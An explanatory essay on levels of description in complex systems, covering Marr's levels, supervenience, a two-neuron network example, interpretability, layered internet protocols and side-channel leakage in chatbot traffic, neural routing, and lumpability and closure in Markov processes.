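# Levels of description in complex systems: why high-level signatures do not map directly onto low-level activity

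## Levels of description and what it means to read one from another

A complex system, such as a brain, a computer network or a large AI model, has many parts that affect one another. People describe such systems at more than one level of detail. A doctor can report that a patient is asleep, or list which nerve cells fired in the last second. An engineer can report that a web page is loading, or list the packets of data crossing a cable. Even when both descriptions of a system are correct, it can be very hard to derive one from the other.

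A *level of description* is a choice of variables, together with the rules relating them. Gas in a bottle is about the simplest case. A coarse description uses a few variables (temperature, pressure, volume) and a law that relates them, while a fine description uses the position and velocity of every molecule and the laws of motion. The reading on a pressure gauge is a *signature*, a pattern that someone measures over all or much of a system and takes as the mark of a high-level state. One molecule bouncing off the glass is a *low-level event*, a change in one small component.

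The temperature of a thin gas depends on the average energy of motion of its molecules. Three molecules with energies of 1, 2 and 3 units have an average energy of 2, and so do three with energies of 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 1 and 5. Three molecules are too few to have a temperature in any useful sense, but the arithmetic is the same for a bottle of gas. A rule that maps many detailed states to one broader state, as averaging does here, is called a *coarse-graining*.

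In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), the philosopher Christian List describes each level as dividing the possible states of the world into classes and ignoring the differences within each class. One level is higher than another if its division is strictly coarser. Levels need not form a single ranking under this definition. Biology and geology, for example, may both be higher than physics, with neither higher than the other. Similarly, sorting the gas's states by temperature and sorting them by how many molecules are in the left half of the bottle are both coarse-grainings, but neither is coarser than the other.

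### Marr's three levels

Unlike a gas, a brain or a computer has a task to perform. The best-known scheme of levels for such systems comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who built computational theories of vision. Marr (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*.

The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These conditions do not quite define addition, though Marr calls it a theorem that they do. Cubing two prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root also meets all four conditions,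 but gives a total of about 4.5 for goods priced at 3 and 4. Ruling this out takes a further rule, for instance that one more one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent.

The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to work on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. You can tell at a glance whether a decimal numeral is a power of ten, but not whether it is a power of two. The usual procedure for decimal digits starts with the rightmost column and carries.

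The *implementation* level consists of the physical parts. A child with a pencil and the transistors in a cash register may implement the same carrying procedure. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to run the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms easier to run than others, and the task rules out most algorithms, but plenty of choice remains. A finding may therefore call for explanation at one level and hardly at all at another. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of the eye's physical machinery. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain with two stable states presumably takes part, but a full explanation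 also has to include the fact that the flat drawing has two equally good readings in three dimensions.

Marr and Poggio's first version of the scheme, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), listed four "nearly independent" levels, with separate entries for mechanisms and hardware. Poggio later recalled that the two had started from work on fly vision, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Identifying a computation requires more than recording behaviour, because it involves a claim about which function the behaviour carries out, and several functions may fit the same recordings.

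### Size, parts and abstraction

"Level" has other uses, and people switch between them without noticing. The philosopher of science Carl Craver distinguishes several of them in *Levels* (2015).

Sometimes a higher level just means bigger things. Big and small things often act on each other, like the five-millimetre louse and thirteen-metre gray whale in Craver's example. The relation of part to whole is stricter, because the smaller thing must belong to the larger one, as a grain of sand belongs to a sand pile. The louse is not part of the whale. The grain contributes to the pile's mass, but that mass can change without the grain changing.

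Levels of abstraction are different descriptions of the same thing. Craver calls them levels of realization and counts Marr's levels among them. For example, the carrying procedure is the whole cash register under another description, not a part of it. Levels of description are also levels in this sense.

The distinction affects which questions make sense. Craver retells a story about an early Betty Crocker cookbook, which said that a microwave oven excites the molecules of the soup, and that these rub together and heat the soup by friction. The heat of the soup *is* the motion of its molecules, but the cookbook treated it as a further effect of that motion. Asking how the transistors cause the addition makes the same mistake, because the addition consists in the wired-up transistors operating.

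A single nerve cell and a brain-wide rhythm differ in all of these ways at once, which is probably why people confuse the senses of "level". In *Levels of Organization*, Markus Eronen argues for dropping one popular sense, "levels of organization", because biologists can use scale and composition for everything they want from it.

### A dependence that gives no translation

Nearly everyone who writes about levels accepts that two systems cannot differ at a high level without also differing at a low level. If two bottles of gas match molecule for molecule, they must have the same temperature. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco in every microphysical detail. The copy must share the original's colours, shapes and weight, but it will not sell for the same price, because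 price also depends on who painted it.

So the dependence holds only if the low-level description covers enough of the world, and this applies to computations as well as paintings. Craver points out that a subtraction procedure can carry out division, since the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms. A complete record of what happens inside a device running the procedure could be identical in both uses. The uses differ in what people feed into the device and how they interpret the result.

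Even where one level supervenes on another, knowing this is not very informative, because supervenience is only a pattern of variation and does not explain why the pattern holds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the deliberately silly example that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because arithmetic cannot differ at all and so cannot differ without a difference in the shirt.

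List treats supervenience as a function from low-level states to high-level states, in which each low-level state determines one high-level state and often many low-level states determine the same one. *Reduction*, in the sense List uses for languages, requires more. There must be a function that translates every high-level sentence into a low-level sentence with the same content, while preserving negation and consistency. Such a translation implies supervenience, because all the high-level sentences whose translations are true in a given full low-level state together pick out exactly one high-level state. But supervenience does not guarantee that such a translation exists, or that a person could work it out.

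Reading up and reading down go wrong for different reasons. Reading up requires the right grouping of low-level details. Someone with a complete list of molecular velocities can calculate the temperature, but has to know to average the energies. Nothing in the list distinguishes that average from the endless other quantities one could compute, such as the total energy of every third molecule. Someone with only the temperature cannot recover the velocities, because an enormous number of different sets of velocities give the same temperature. This is an example of *multiple realisation*, in which different low-level arrangements produce the same high-level state.

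### Two neurons

Artificial neural networks show both problems in a few lines of arithmetic. A *neuron* in such a network is a small calculation, named after the cell. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, which has hardly changed since the beginning. Neurons are connected by links, each with a number called its *weight*, and each neuron's output, or *activation*, depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. Neurons usually come in *layers*, with each layer feeding the next, and the activations of one layer, listed in order, form an *activation vector*. During *training*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the network's outputs towards the wanted ones.

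Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly *transformers*, a design in which the processing at one position in a text can draw on information from other positions. They work on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and their basic training is to predict the next token from the ones before it. The biggest networks have trillions of weights, which engineers did not choose individually.

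Two neurons with hand-picked weights are enough for an example. Together they take two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and 0 otherwise.

- Network A: neuron 1 computes *a* + *b*, and neuron 2 computes *a* + *b* − 1. The output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2.
- Network B: neuron 1 computes *a* − *b*, and neuron 2 computes *b* − *a*. The output is the sum of the two.

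| Inputs (*a*, *b*) | Activation vector in A | Activation vector in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Reading up from single neurons does not reveal the task in network A, because neither neuron stands for "the inputs differ". Neuron 1 is most active when both inputs are 1 and therefore match. A researcher who examined the neurons one at a time might correctly report that neuron 1 counts the ones and neuron 2 detects a pair of them, but the task appears only in a particular combination of the two. The right combination also differs between the networks. Adding the activations works in B, but in A it gives 3 for the inputs 1, 1.

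The description "outputs 1 when the inputs differ" fits both networks, so we can't read down from it to one particular network. No test of inputs and outputs can separate them, because they agree in all four cases. In Marr's terms, they share a computation but differ in algorithm. Network A counts the ones and then cancels the count of two, while network B takes the difference in each direction. Network A's neurons also give the same vector for 0, 1 and for 1, 0, so their activity doesn't show which input was the 1, while the activity of network B's neurons does.

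### Marr's scheme in interpretability

*Interpretability* is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. In 2024 two groups proposed that it should borrow neuroscience's multilevel approach. One group, He et al. (2024), argued in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that the field should adopt the conceptual frameworks, including Marr's, and the methods that neuroscientists have developed over several generations. They think a complex neural system is best understood by studying several levels together, which for the brain are behaviour, wiring, populations of cells and single cells.

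In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies find a component that affects some behaviour but don't explain what the component does. They cite work on a GPT language model in which researchers located the layers that carried a fact, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers misidentified what the layers do because they lacked a step-by-step account.

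Their remedy is a version of Marr's scheme with four levels, and they work it through for the recall of facts:

- The computational problem is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?).
- A candidate algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, of everything associated with "capital", and of everything associated with the pair, then combines the scores and returns the highest, which should be Paris.
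- A primitive operation that could do the raising is a key-value memory, in which a "key" vector detects a pattern in the input and a matching "value" vector supplies the associated information.
- The implementation is the set of layers in the transformer that behave like such a memory.

This is more a sketch of a mechanism than a finding, but each part can be proven wrong separately, so it is easier to test than a claim that gives only a location. Vilas and colleagues also warn that neural parts and cognitive functions rarely match one to one.

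Marr's levels have since become common in writing about language models, though they are applied with varying strictness. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) uses them to argue that experiments with prompts and studies of a model's internals meet at the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) roughly sorts research on explaining such models by the three levels. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) raises an objection from linguistics, where researchers use language models to measure surprisal, or how unexpected a word is in its context. The paper argues that researchers who pick the model whose surprisal values best fit human data have chosen a particular algorithm, so they cannot simply present the result as a theory at the computational level.

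Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels a neural network belongs to. Vilas and colleagues place a transformer's layers and neurons at the implementation level. Griffiths and colleagues place a network's internal processes and representations at the algorithmic level, and use symbolic systems such as logic and grammar to describe the problem at the level above. On that reading, the implementation would be the chips. Two researchers can therefore agree on every activation in a model and still disagree about which level they are looking at.

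## How a layered network protocol turns one message into many low-level events

Unlike a two-neuron network, the internet is too big to write out in full, but engineers can still trace how "a web page is loading" relates to the packets on a cable because they designed the system and published its rules, called *protocols*. A protocol specifies what computers send each other, in what format, and how each should respond.

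Braden (1989), in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, divides the internet's protocols into four layers:

- The *application* layer has the protocols that programs such as browsers and web servers use.
- The *transport* layer carries data between programs on two machines. The classic protocol for web pages is TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol.
- The *internet* layer, or IP, moves data from machine to machine across many networks, without guaranteeing delivery.
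- The *link* layer moves data over a single connection, such as an Ethernet cable.

Each layer has its own variables and rules, so each is also a level of description. A browser handles requests and replies, and an Ethernet card handles frames.

### From one page to seven frames

Suppose a server sends a browser a 10,000-byte page. The server program passes the page to TCP as one stream of bytes, and TCP cuts the stream into *segments*. TCP gives each segment a header that includes a sequence number for the segment's first byte. IP adds its own header with the addresses of the two machines, which makes a *datagram*, and Ethernet puts the datagram in a *frame*. Engineers call this repeated wrapping *encapsulation*.

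The number of pieces depends on how much fits in a frame. *A Standard for the Transmission of IP Datagrams over Ethernet Networks* (Hornig, 1984) limits a datagram on an Ethernet to 1,500 bytes. The IP and TCP headers are 20 bytes each, which leaves 1,460 bytes for data. Six full segments carry 8,760 bytes of the 10,000-byte page, and a seventh carries the remaining 1,240.

Each frame also contains 58 bytes that aren't part of the page. TCP and IP use 40 of them, and Ethernet uses the other 18, including a checksum at the end. Over seven frames, that adds up to 406 bytes. The actual total is usually a little higher because most TCP headers include optional fields.

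A segment can end in the middle of a word. Eddy writes in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, that TCP "guarantees no correlation" between the boundaries of segments and the chunks in which a program reads or writes its data. The number of segments, seven here, depends on the connection as well as the page. When two machines open a connection, each can announce the largest segment it will accept. If the browser's machine announces nothing, the server has to assume 536 bytes, or 1,220 under IPv6, a newer version of IP with a 40-byte header.

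| How the page travels | Segments sent | Header bytes | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,460 bytes per segment | 7 | 406 | 10,406 |
| The same, with one full segment lost and resent | 8 | 464 | 11,924 |
| Up to 1,220 bytes per segment (IPv6) | 9 | 702 | 10,702 |
| Up to 536 bytes per segment | 19 | 1,102 | 11,102 |

The browser shows the same page in all four cases. Timing can also vary. Under a common rule called the Nagle algorithm, a sender holds back any segment that isn't full while earlier data is unacknowledged. The last 1,240 bytes may therefore wait until the other end has acknowledged the first six segments, unless the server program has turned the rule off.

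### Loss, resending and reassembly

Routers between the server and the browser pass datagrams from one network to the next. A router strips off the incoming frame, reads the destination address and builds a new frame for the next link. If the route has ten links, seven segments produce seventy frames. Routers keep no record of connections and forward each datagram independently, so two pieces of the same page can take different routes.

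Other traffic uses the same cables, so frames from a video call or somebody else's download may come between the third and fourth pieces of the page. The receiving machine sorts the frames by the two addresses and two *port numbers*, which identify the programs at either end. Engineers call this sharing *multiplexing*.

Braden warns that datagrams may arrive "damaged, duplicated, out of order, or not at all". TCP uses sequence numbers to make up for this. If the two machines start counting at 5,000 when they open the connection, the page's first byte is number 5,001 and the third segment starts at 7,921. If that segment goes missing, the browser's machine can store the later ones, but it keeps sending acknowledgements with the number 7,921, the next byte it needs. The server eventually resends the missing segment. The browser's machine can then put all 10,000 bytes in order, acknowledge them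 with the number 15,001 and pass them to the browser.

If one of the page's seven segments is lost, the server sends eight segments in total. It may also send eight if all seven arrive but the final acknowledgement is lost, because the server may resend the last segment after a timeout. The browser's machine then discards the duplicate. An observer who counts eight segments leaving the server therefore can't tell whether any of the page was lost on the way.

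### Why a packet means little by itself

Someone who copies the third segment from a cable has 1,460 bytes from the middle of a stream. The headers show which connection the bytes belong to and their place in the order. But to work out their position in the page from the sequence number, 7,921, the person must know that the count started at 5,000. Each of the two machines keeps that starting number in a record for as long as the connection lasts. The bytes might continue a picture or a line of text, depending on what the browser requested and what the first two segments contained.

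Encryption hides even more. Most websites use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the page with a key that only the two ends have, before TCP divides it into segments. This adds a few bytes, but the example still comes to seven segments. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) measured how evenly byte values were spread in two collections of encrypted traffic and found 7.97 and 7.95 bits per byte, where 8 would mean that all 256 possible values were equally common. Compressed pictures also score close to 8, so a high score doesn't prove that data are unreadable, but it does mean that counting byte values reveals almost nothing.

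A packet can be interpreted as part of a web page only with its headers, the records kept by the computers at both ends of the connection, and the encryption key. The standards describe every step of this process, but a complete recording of the traffic on the cable would still omit most of the information needed to interpret it.

### What the traffic reveals anyway

Encryption can't hide everything, because the network needs some information to deliver the data. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) lists addresses, packet lengths and timestamps among what stays visible. Over a whole connection, the lengths and timings can form a signature of the activity that produced them.

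McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much such a signature reveals about conversations with AI chatbots. Many chatbots send their replies a token at a time so that the user can start reading at once. TLS encrypts each piece, but the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant, so a longer token produces a longer piece of encrypted data, whose length an eavesdropper can measure.

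The test topic was the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 chatbot models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and timings to pick out the money-laundering conversations, then tested the classifiers on phrasings they had held back from training.

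For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines *precision* (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with *recall* (the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged). The lowest score was about 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic. Adding random padding to the replies of one Microsoft-hosted model lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

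McDonald and Bar Or projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. For the same number of models, they estimated 100% precision while catching at least a fifth of the target conversations. This goes well beyond what the data can show. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test and none had set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, against an average of 0.2 correct hits. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively, and the finding that sizes and timings carry information about the topic doesn't depend on them.

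The classifier detects only whether a conversation is about the legality of money laundering, a topic the researchers chose in advance. It doesn't recover the conversation. "The cat sat" and "the dog ran" have the same word lengths, so word lengths alone can't distinguish them. An eavesdropper interested in a different topic would have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

Earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, which McDonald and Bar Or describe, is a partial exception. Weiss and colleagues did try to recover the text, using a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from a sequence of token lengths. But much of the output has to come from the probabilities the language model assigns to sentences.

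A signature learned on one network may also fail on another. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of encrypted traffic from large networks in different countries, both from October 2021, and aligns them so that classifiers have the same task on each, identifying which of 25 services a connection went to. Classifiers trained on one network and tested on the other scored between 30% and 40% at best. Random guessing among 25 equally common services would score 4%, so some of what the classifiers learned carried over, but their scores were far below the near-perfect figures common in this field.

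Part of the reason is that sizes and timings depend on the network as well as on the message. *GETA* (2026) lists congestion, resending and changes in maximum packet size among the factors that distort them. Some of the high accuracy figures also come from classifiers using misleading clues, such as fields that identify the endpoints. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that in recent reassessments, accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points once researchers removed such clues and kept related packets from appearing in both the training and the test data.

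### The internet as a model for the brain

Brains also must carry signals from many senders to many receivers over shared connections. Graham (2023) proposes the internet as a model for this in *Nine insights from internet engineering that help us understand brain network communication*. Neuroscientists usually ask what a neuron's activity represents. Graham suggests also treating spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, as messages, and asking what route they take and how they avoid interfering with each other.

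A packet passing through an internet router goes up only as far as the internet layer. The router handles the address, and the contents matter only at the two ends. Graham wonders whether the same is true of many neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Researchers can use the edges in a picture to predict fairly well when certain cells in the visual cortex will fire, and they often take this to mean that the cells represent edges. But a cell that only relays a signal about edges would also fire in step with them.

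Graham discusses in detail a 1999 study of single neurons by Nádasdy and colleagues. They recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, in 18 rats that were sleeping or running in a wheel. They picked out four neurons and looked for patterns of spikes that seemed to pass from one neuron to another. They then shuffled the spike trains and kept only patterns whose timing was unlikely to be due to chance.

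Each path Graham describes turned up at least a dozen times. Some delays were longer than 100 milliseconds, which suggests that the signals went through other cells on the way. The patterns also differed between behaviours. If these patterns are messages, neurons can send them to different targets, and to the same target by different routes.

However, Graham calls the results ambiguous. Nádasdy and colleagues didn't measure how the neurons were connected, and the patterns might be artefacts of the analysis. An unrecorded cell might also have driven all four neurons through chains of different lengths, so the same pattern reached each neuron at a different time. Graham replies that this could still involve flexible routing, since the chains would have to preserve the pattern and change their delays from one occasion to the next. But several unrecorded cells, each with its own fixed delays,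 could produce a variety of patterns without rerouting.

An engineer can settle such questions about internet traffic by reading the addresses and sequence numbers, but nobody has found anything like an address on a neural spike. Graham names addressing as a major difficulty for the model and says that explicit headers may not be necessary in the brain. Some other parallels, such as resending lost signals, would require neurons to store copies, which is also hypothetical. Graham presents the internet as a metaphor that could lead to testable models and says that the brain is not literally an internet.

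### How engineers move between levels

Unlike Graham, who borrows the internet's design, Coward borrows the way engineers think about computers. In *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, Coward notes that no designer could keep track of trillions of transistors at once, so engineers use a hierarchy of descriptions that become more approximate towards the top. A designer can follow a whole operation roughly, in terms of processors and memory, or a small part of it precisely, in terms of logic gates. To understand the machine, the designer has to switch constantly between the two.

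Coward argues that switching between levels works for two reasons. First, computers consist of modules within modules, and much more information passes inside a module than between modules. Second, engineers can describe what happens at every level with the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. A high-level instruction is a combination of lower-level ones, so translating it downwards is straightforward. Even so, modules don't correspond to the features a user sees, since any one feature draws on many modules that each serve many features.

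Coward thinks brains allow a similar hierarchy, but doesn't think they work like computers. The two kinds of process would be detecting a condition and recommending a behaviour. Groups of neurons in the cortex detect conditions, and deeper structures called the basal ganglia weigh the recommendations and select a behaviour, which may be to let one part of the cortex send information to another.

Coward gives the example of a person who hears the question "What happened at your traffic accident?" At the top level, the words activate conditions that often occurred together with "traffic" and "accident" in the past. These conditions count in favor of activating others that were active during the accident, until the pattern of active conditions is close enough to the original for the person to describe it.

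At a lower level, this release of information is a change in the timing of spikes. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron peaks after about 2 milliseconds and then fades, so two spikes hardly reinforce each other unless they arrive within about 5 milliseconds. Neurons in one region normally fire at scattered times, but the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, can impose a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second. This rhythm bunches their spikes together and makes the receiving neurons much more likely to fire.

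Most accounts of the brain lack this kind of translation between levels, though the translation is only as good as the hierarchy it relies on. Coward's evidence for modules is largely that connections are denser within brain structures than between them. That makes it plausible that one can study a structure partly by itself. But the details inside a structure could still affect the rest of the brain, because even a few connections can pass on a lot of detail. Neuroscientists' usual methods also explained little when researchers tried them on a microprocessor, even though a microprocessor certainly has such a hierarchy.

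### Levels that nobody designed

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts that such hierarchies carry over to brains. Marr introduced his levels with machines such as the cash register, and Chirimuuta argues that this was no accident, because the levels follow the steps an engineer takes to build a device. A programmer who writes in Python can ignore the machine code because other engineers have made sure that it carries out the Python commands correctly. They have designed each component so that only its inputs and outputs matter to the rest of the system, and nobody has done this for the brain.

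The best-known reason to expect it anyway comes from Herbert Simon's influential work on complex systems in the 1960s, which compared evolution to watchmaking. A watchmaker who first builds stable sub-assemblies is far more likely to finish a watch than one who assembles it piece by piece, and by the same reasoning complex organisms should consist of fairly independent parts. Coward similarly argues that natural selection favours brains that can learn something new without disrupting what they already do.

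Chirimuuta answers that evolution is more like tinkering. It often gives a second function to a part that already has one, so parts end up with several functions and connections run across levels. Chemical signalling within and between cells may matter to thinking as well as keeping the cells alive. Researchers long assumed that glial cells, which don't fire spikes, only supported the neurons, but this now seems to be wrong. In a computer, by contrast, it is clear which properties of a transistor process information and which just hold the device together.

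The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Chirimuuta quotes, used a radio as an example. Its tuner and amplifier are groups of resistors, capacitors and transistors, and each group has a narrow job, but an arbitrary handful of connected parts from the same radio does not. Haugeland argued that even if neurons were the right basic components, groups of them might not form anything like a tuner.

Designed layers aren't fully separate either, so the objection shouldn't be overstated. Braden concedes that "strict layering is an imperfect model" of the internet. For instance, the checksum in a TCP header also covers the addresses, which belong to the layer below. McDonald and Bar Or's attack works because the sizes of encrypted data sent over the network reveal the lengths of tokens, which belong to the application layer. Chirimuuta accepts that people may need some scheme of levels to understand brains,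 and objects mainly to treating that scheme as a fact about the brain.

Trained neural networks are machines, but they are on the brain's side of this divide. Chirimuuta notes that networks which organise themselves lack the transparency that made machines attractive as models. In a transformer, engineers decide where each layer ends and how many numbers it passes to the next. Training determines what those numbers represent, and no published standard lists their meanings as Eddy's does for the fields of a TCP header. A group of low-level states can stand in for its members under certain formal conditions. Engineers can design a system to meet those conditions, but researchers have to find out whether a brain or a trained network meets them.

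## When low-level events can be grouped into a higher-level one

Packets on a cable are easy to sort into connections because their headers contain addresses and port numbers. Most low-level events lack such labels, so anyone grouping them into higher-level events has to decide which ones belong together and where each group begins and ends. Even then, the groups make up a usable level of description only if they follow rules of their own.

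### From a log to activities

*Process mining* is a branch of computer science that uses the logs of an organisation's computer systems to work out how the organisation operates. These logs usually record much smaller steps than staff would mention when describing their work, so process miners group logged events into recognisable activities. They call this grouping *event abstraction*.

Suppose a hospital's log has these entries for one patient:

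| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Nurse opens the patient's record |
| 09:02 | Nurse scans the patient's wristband |
| 09:03 | Nurse scans a drug |
| 09:11 | Nurse opens the patient's record |
| 09:12 | Nurse scans a drug |
| 09:14 | Nurse saves a note |

The nurse is probably giving medication, but that label appears nowhere in the log. Nurses also open a patient's record to brief the next shift or prepare a discharge, so the same type of event occurs in several activities. A single entry can also belong to two activities, for example if the nurse opens the record at 09:00 both to give a drug and to check whether the patient can go home.

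The same activity can also leave different traces. When the wristband scanner is broken, a nurse types in the patient's number and a colleague confirms it. A program that looks for a wristband scan followed by a drug scan will miss all of these cases.

It can also be hard to tell where one activity ends and the next begins. A simple rule is to start a new activity after a long enough pause. The longest pause here is the eight minutes between 09:03 and 09:11, so a five-minute limit splits the six entries into two activities, while a ten-minute limit groups them into one. The nurse knows whether this was two rounds of medication or one interrupted round, but the log is consistent with both.

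Some methods of event abstraction require people to describe the pattern of each activity in advance. Others group events that often occur close together, which takes less work but may produce groups that the people doing the work, such as nurses, would not recognise. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they group a neural network's *features*, the properties it represents, into *supernodes*, which they treat as single units.

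Suppose the hospital settles on a grouping and finds that a nurse checks on the patient within an hour of 90% of medications. If the figure is the same with and without a working scanner, the label "give medication" is enough to predict how often a check follows. But nurses might check more often after typing in the number by hand. The 90% would then be an average over two kinds of medication, and it would change once somebody repaired the scanner.

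### Lumpability

A grouping that avoids this problem is *lumpable*. The idea comes from *Markov chains*, systems that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a chain *strongly lumpable* for a given grouping if the groups also form a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever mix of states the system starts in. This requires every state in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each other group.

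In a system with three states, A, B and C, we can group A with B. If the system moves to C with probability 0.1 from either A or B, then it also moves from the group to C with probability 0.1, regardless of how often it switches between A and B or which of them it is in now.

If B moves to C with probability 0.5 instead, the grouping fails. The group's probability of moving to C is 0.3 when the system is equally likely to be in A or B, but 0.14 when it is in A 90% of the time. The group has no fixed probability of moving to C because that probability depends on how likely the system is to be in A rather than B, which the coarse description leaves out.

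The mix can also change over time. Suppose the system never switches directly between A and B, and starts in either with equal probability. It moves to C on the first step with probability 0.30. Because it tends to leave B sooner than A, a system that is still in the group is more likely to be in A. Its probability of moving to C therefore drops to 0.24 on the second step and 0.19 on the third. To predict the next step, an observer who sees only the groups has to track how long the system has been in the group, even though the underlying chain has no memory.

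Most groupings aren't lumpable, as Rosas and colleagues point out, but an approximately lumpable one may be good enough. If B's probability were 0.11, the group's probability would always be between 0.10 and 0.11. Lumpability also isn't enough to make a level interesting. A single group containing every state is always lumpable, because the system can never leave it.

### Causal states and three kinds of closure

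Coarse descriptions often depend on the past in this way. Rosas and colleagues handle the problem with *causal states*, an idea from computational mechanics. Two histories of a system belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. For example, suppose a lamp flashes on every third press of a button. However long its history, only the number of presses since the last flash matters. That number can be zero, one or two, so there are three causal states. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up an *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine), the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history.

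Rosas and colleagues build two machines for a coarse process. The ε-machine uses only the history of the groups, while the *υ-machine* (upsilon-machine) uses the fine-level history but keeps only the distinctions that help predict the groups.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose C always leads back to A or B with equal probability. When the grouping is lumpable, the ε-machine and the υ-machine both have two states, one for the group and one for C. If B instead moves to C with probability 0.5, the υ-machine has three states, because A and B now lead to different futures. Someone who sees only the groups can't distinguish A from B, so the ε-machine has a separate state for each number of steps since the last visit to C.

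The framework has three ways for a coarse process to be self-contained, or *closed*:

- *Informational closure*: anyone who knows the full history of the groups gains nothing from the fine-level history when predicting what the groups will do.
- *Causal closure*: the states of the ε-machine and the υ-machine match one to one.
- *Computational closure*: each causal state of the coarse process is a group of causal states of the fine one. Simplifying the fine-level machine therefore gives the same result as building a new machine from coarse data.

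Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the grouping depends only on the system's present state, as in all the examples here, these two kinds of closure also guarantee computational closure.

A computationally closed description isn't always informationally closed. For example, suppose a system has four states, with states 1 and 2 coloured red and states 3 and 4 coloured blue. From 1 or 3, the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If it starts in a random state, the sequence of colours looks like tosses of a fair coin, so the ε-machine for the colours has a single state. Merging all the states of any machine gives a single state, so the colours are computationally closed. But they are not informationally closed, because anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next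 colour with certainty.

The coin-toss rule also depends on the random start, because if the system starts in state 1, the next colour is certain to be red. A grouping is *weakly lumpable* if its groups form a Markov chain only for particular starting mixes of states. Rosas and colleagues show that weak lumpability of the causal states is enough for computational closure, while informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability. Informational closure is therefore safer to rely on, because a change in the mix of states can't break it.

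Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure, despite its name, supports conclusions about interventions only if the fine description leaves out nothing relevant. Otherwise, causal closure is a claim about prediction. Researchers who work on *causal abstraction* ask for a direct match between interventions at the two levels.

### A gas and a memory

The Ehrenfest model, one of the case studies by Rosas and colleagues, is a simplified gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. The fine description lists which chamber each molecule is in, while the coarse one gives only the number of molecules in the left chamber.

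With 40 molecules, there are more than a trillion fine states but only 41 possible counts. Suppose the count is 30 and the probability of moving is 0.5. A randomly chosen molecule is on the left three times out of four, so the count falls by one with probability 0.375. It rises by one with probability 0.125 and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the grouping is strongly lumpable. A simulation that tracks only the count is exact, and once the count is set, choosing which molecules go on each side gives no further control over future counts.

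This works because the molecules are interchangeable. If 20 of them moved with probability 0.5 and the other 20 with probability 0.25, a count of 30 would no longer determine the probability that the count falls. That probability would be 0.31 if all the faster molecules were on the left, but 0.25 if all the slower ones were.

In another of their case studies, closure comes from how the system stores information. A *Hopfield network* is a simple model of memory in which neurons are on or off and the connections between them store patterns. Rosas and colleagues describe the network's state by how closely its activity resembles each stored pattern. In a network of 1,000 neurons that stores five patterns, this replaces 1,000 values with five.

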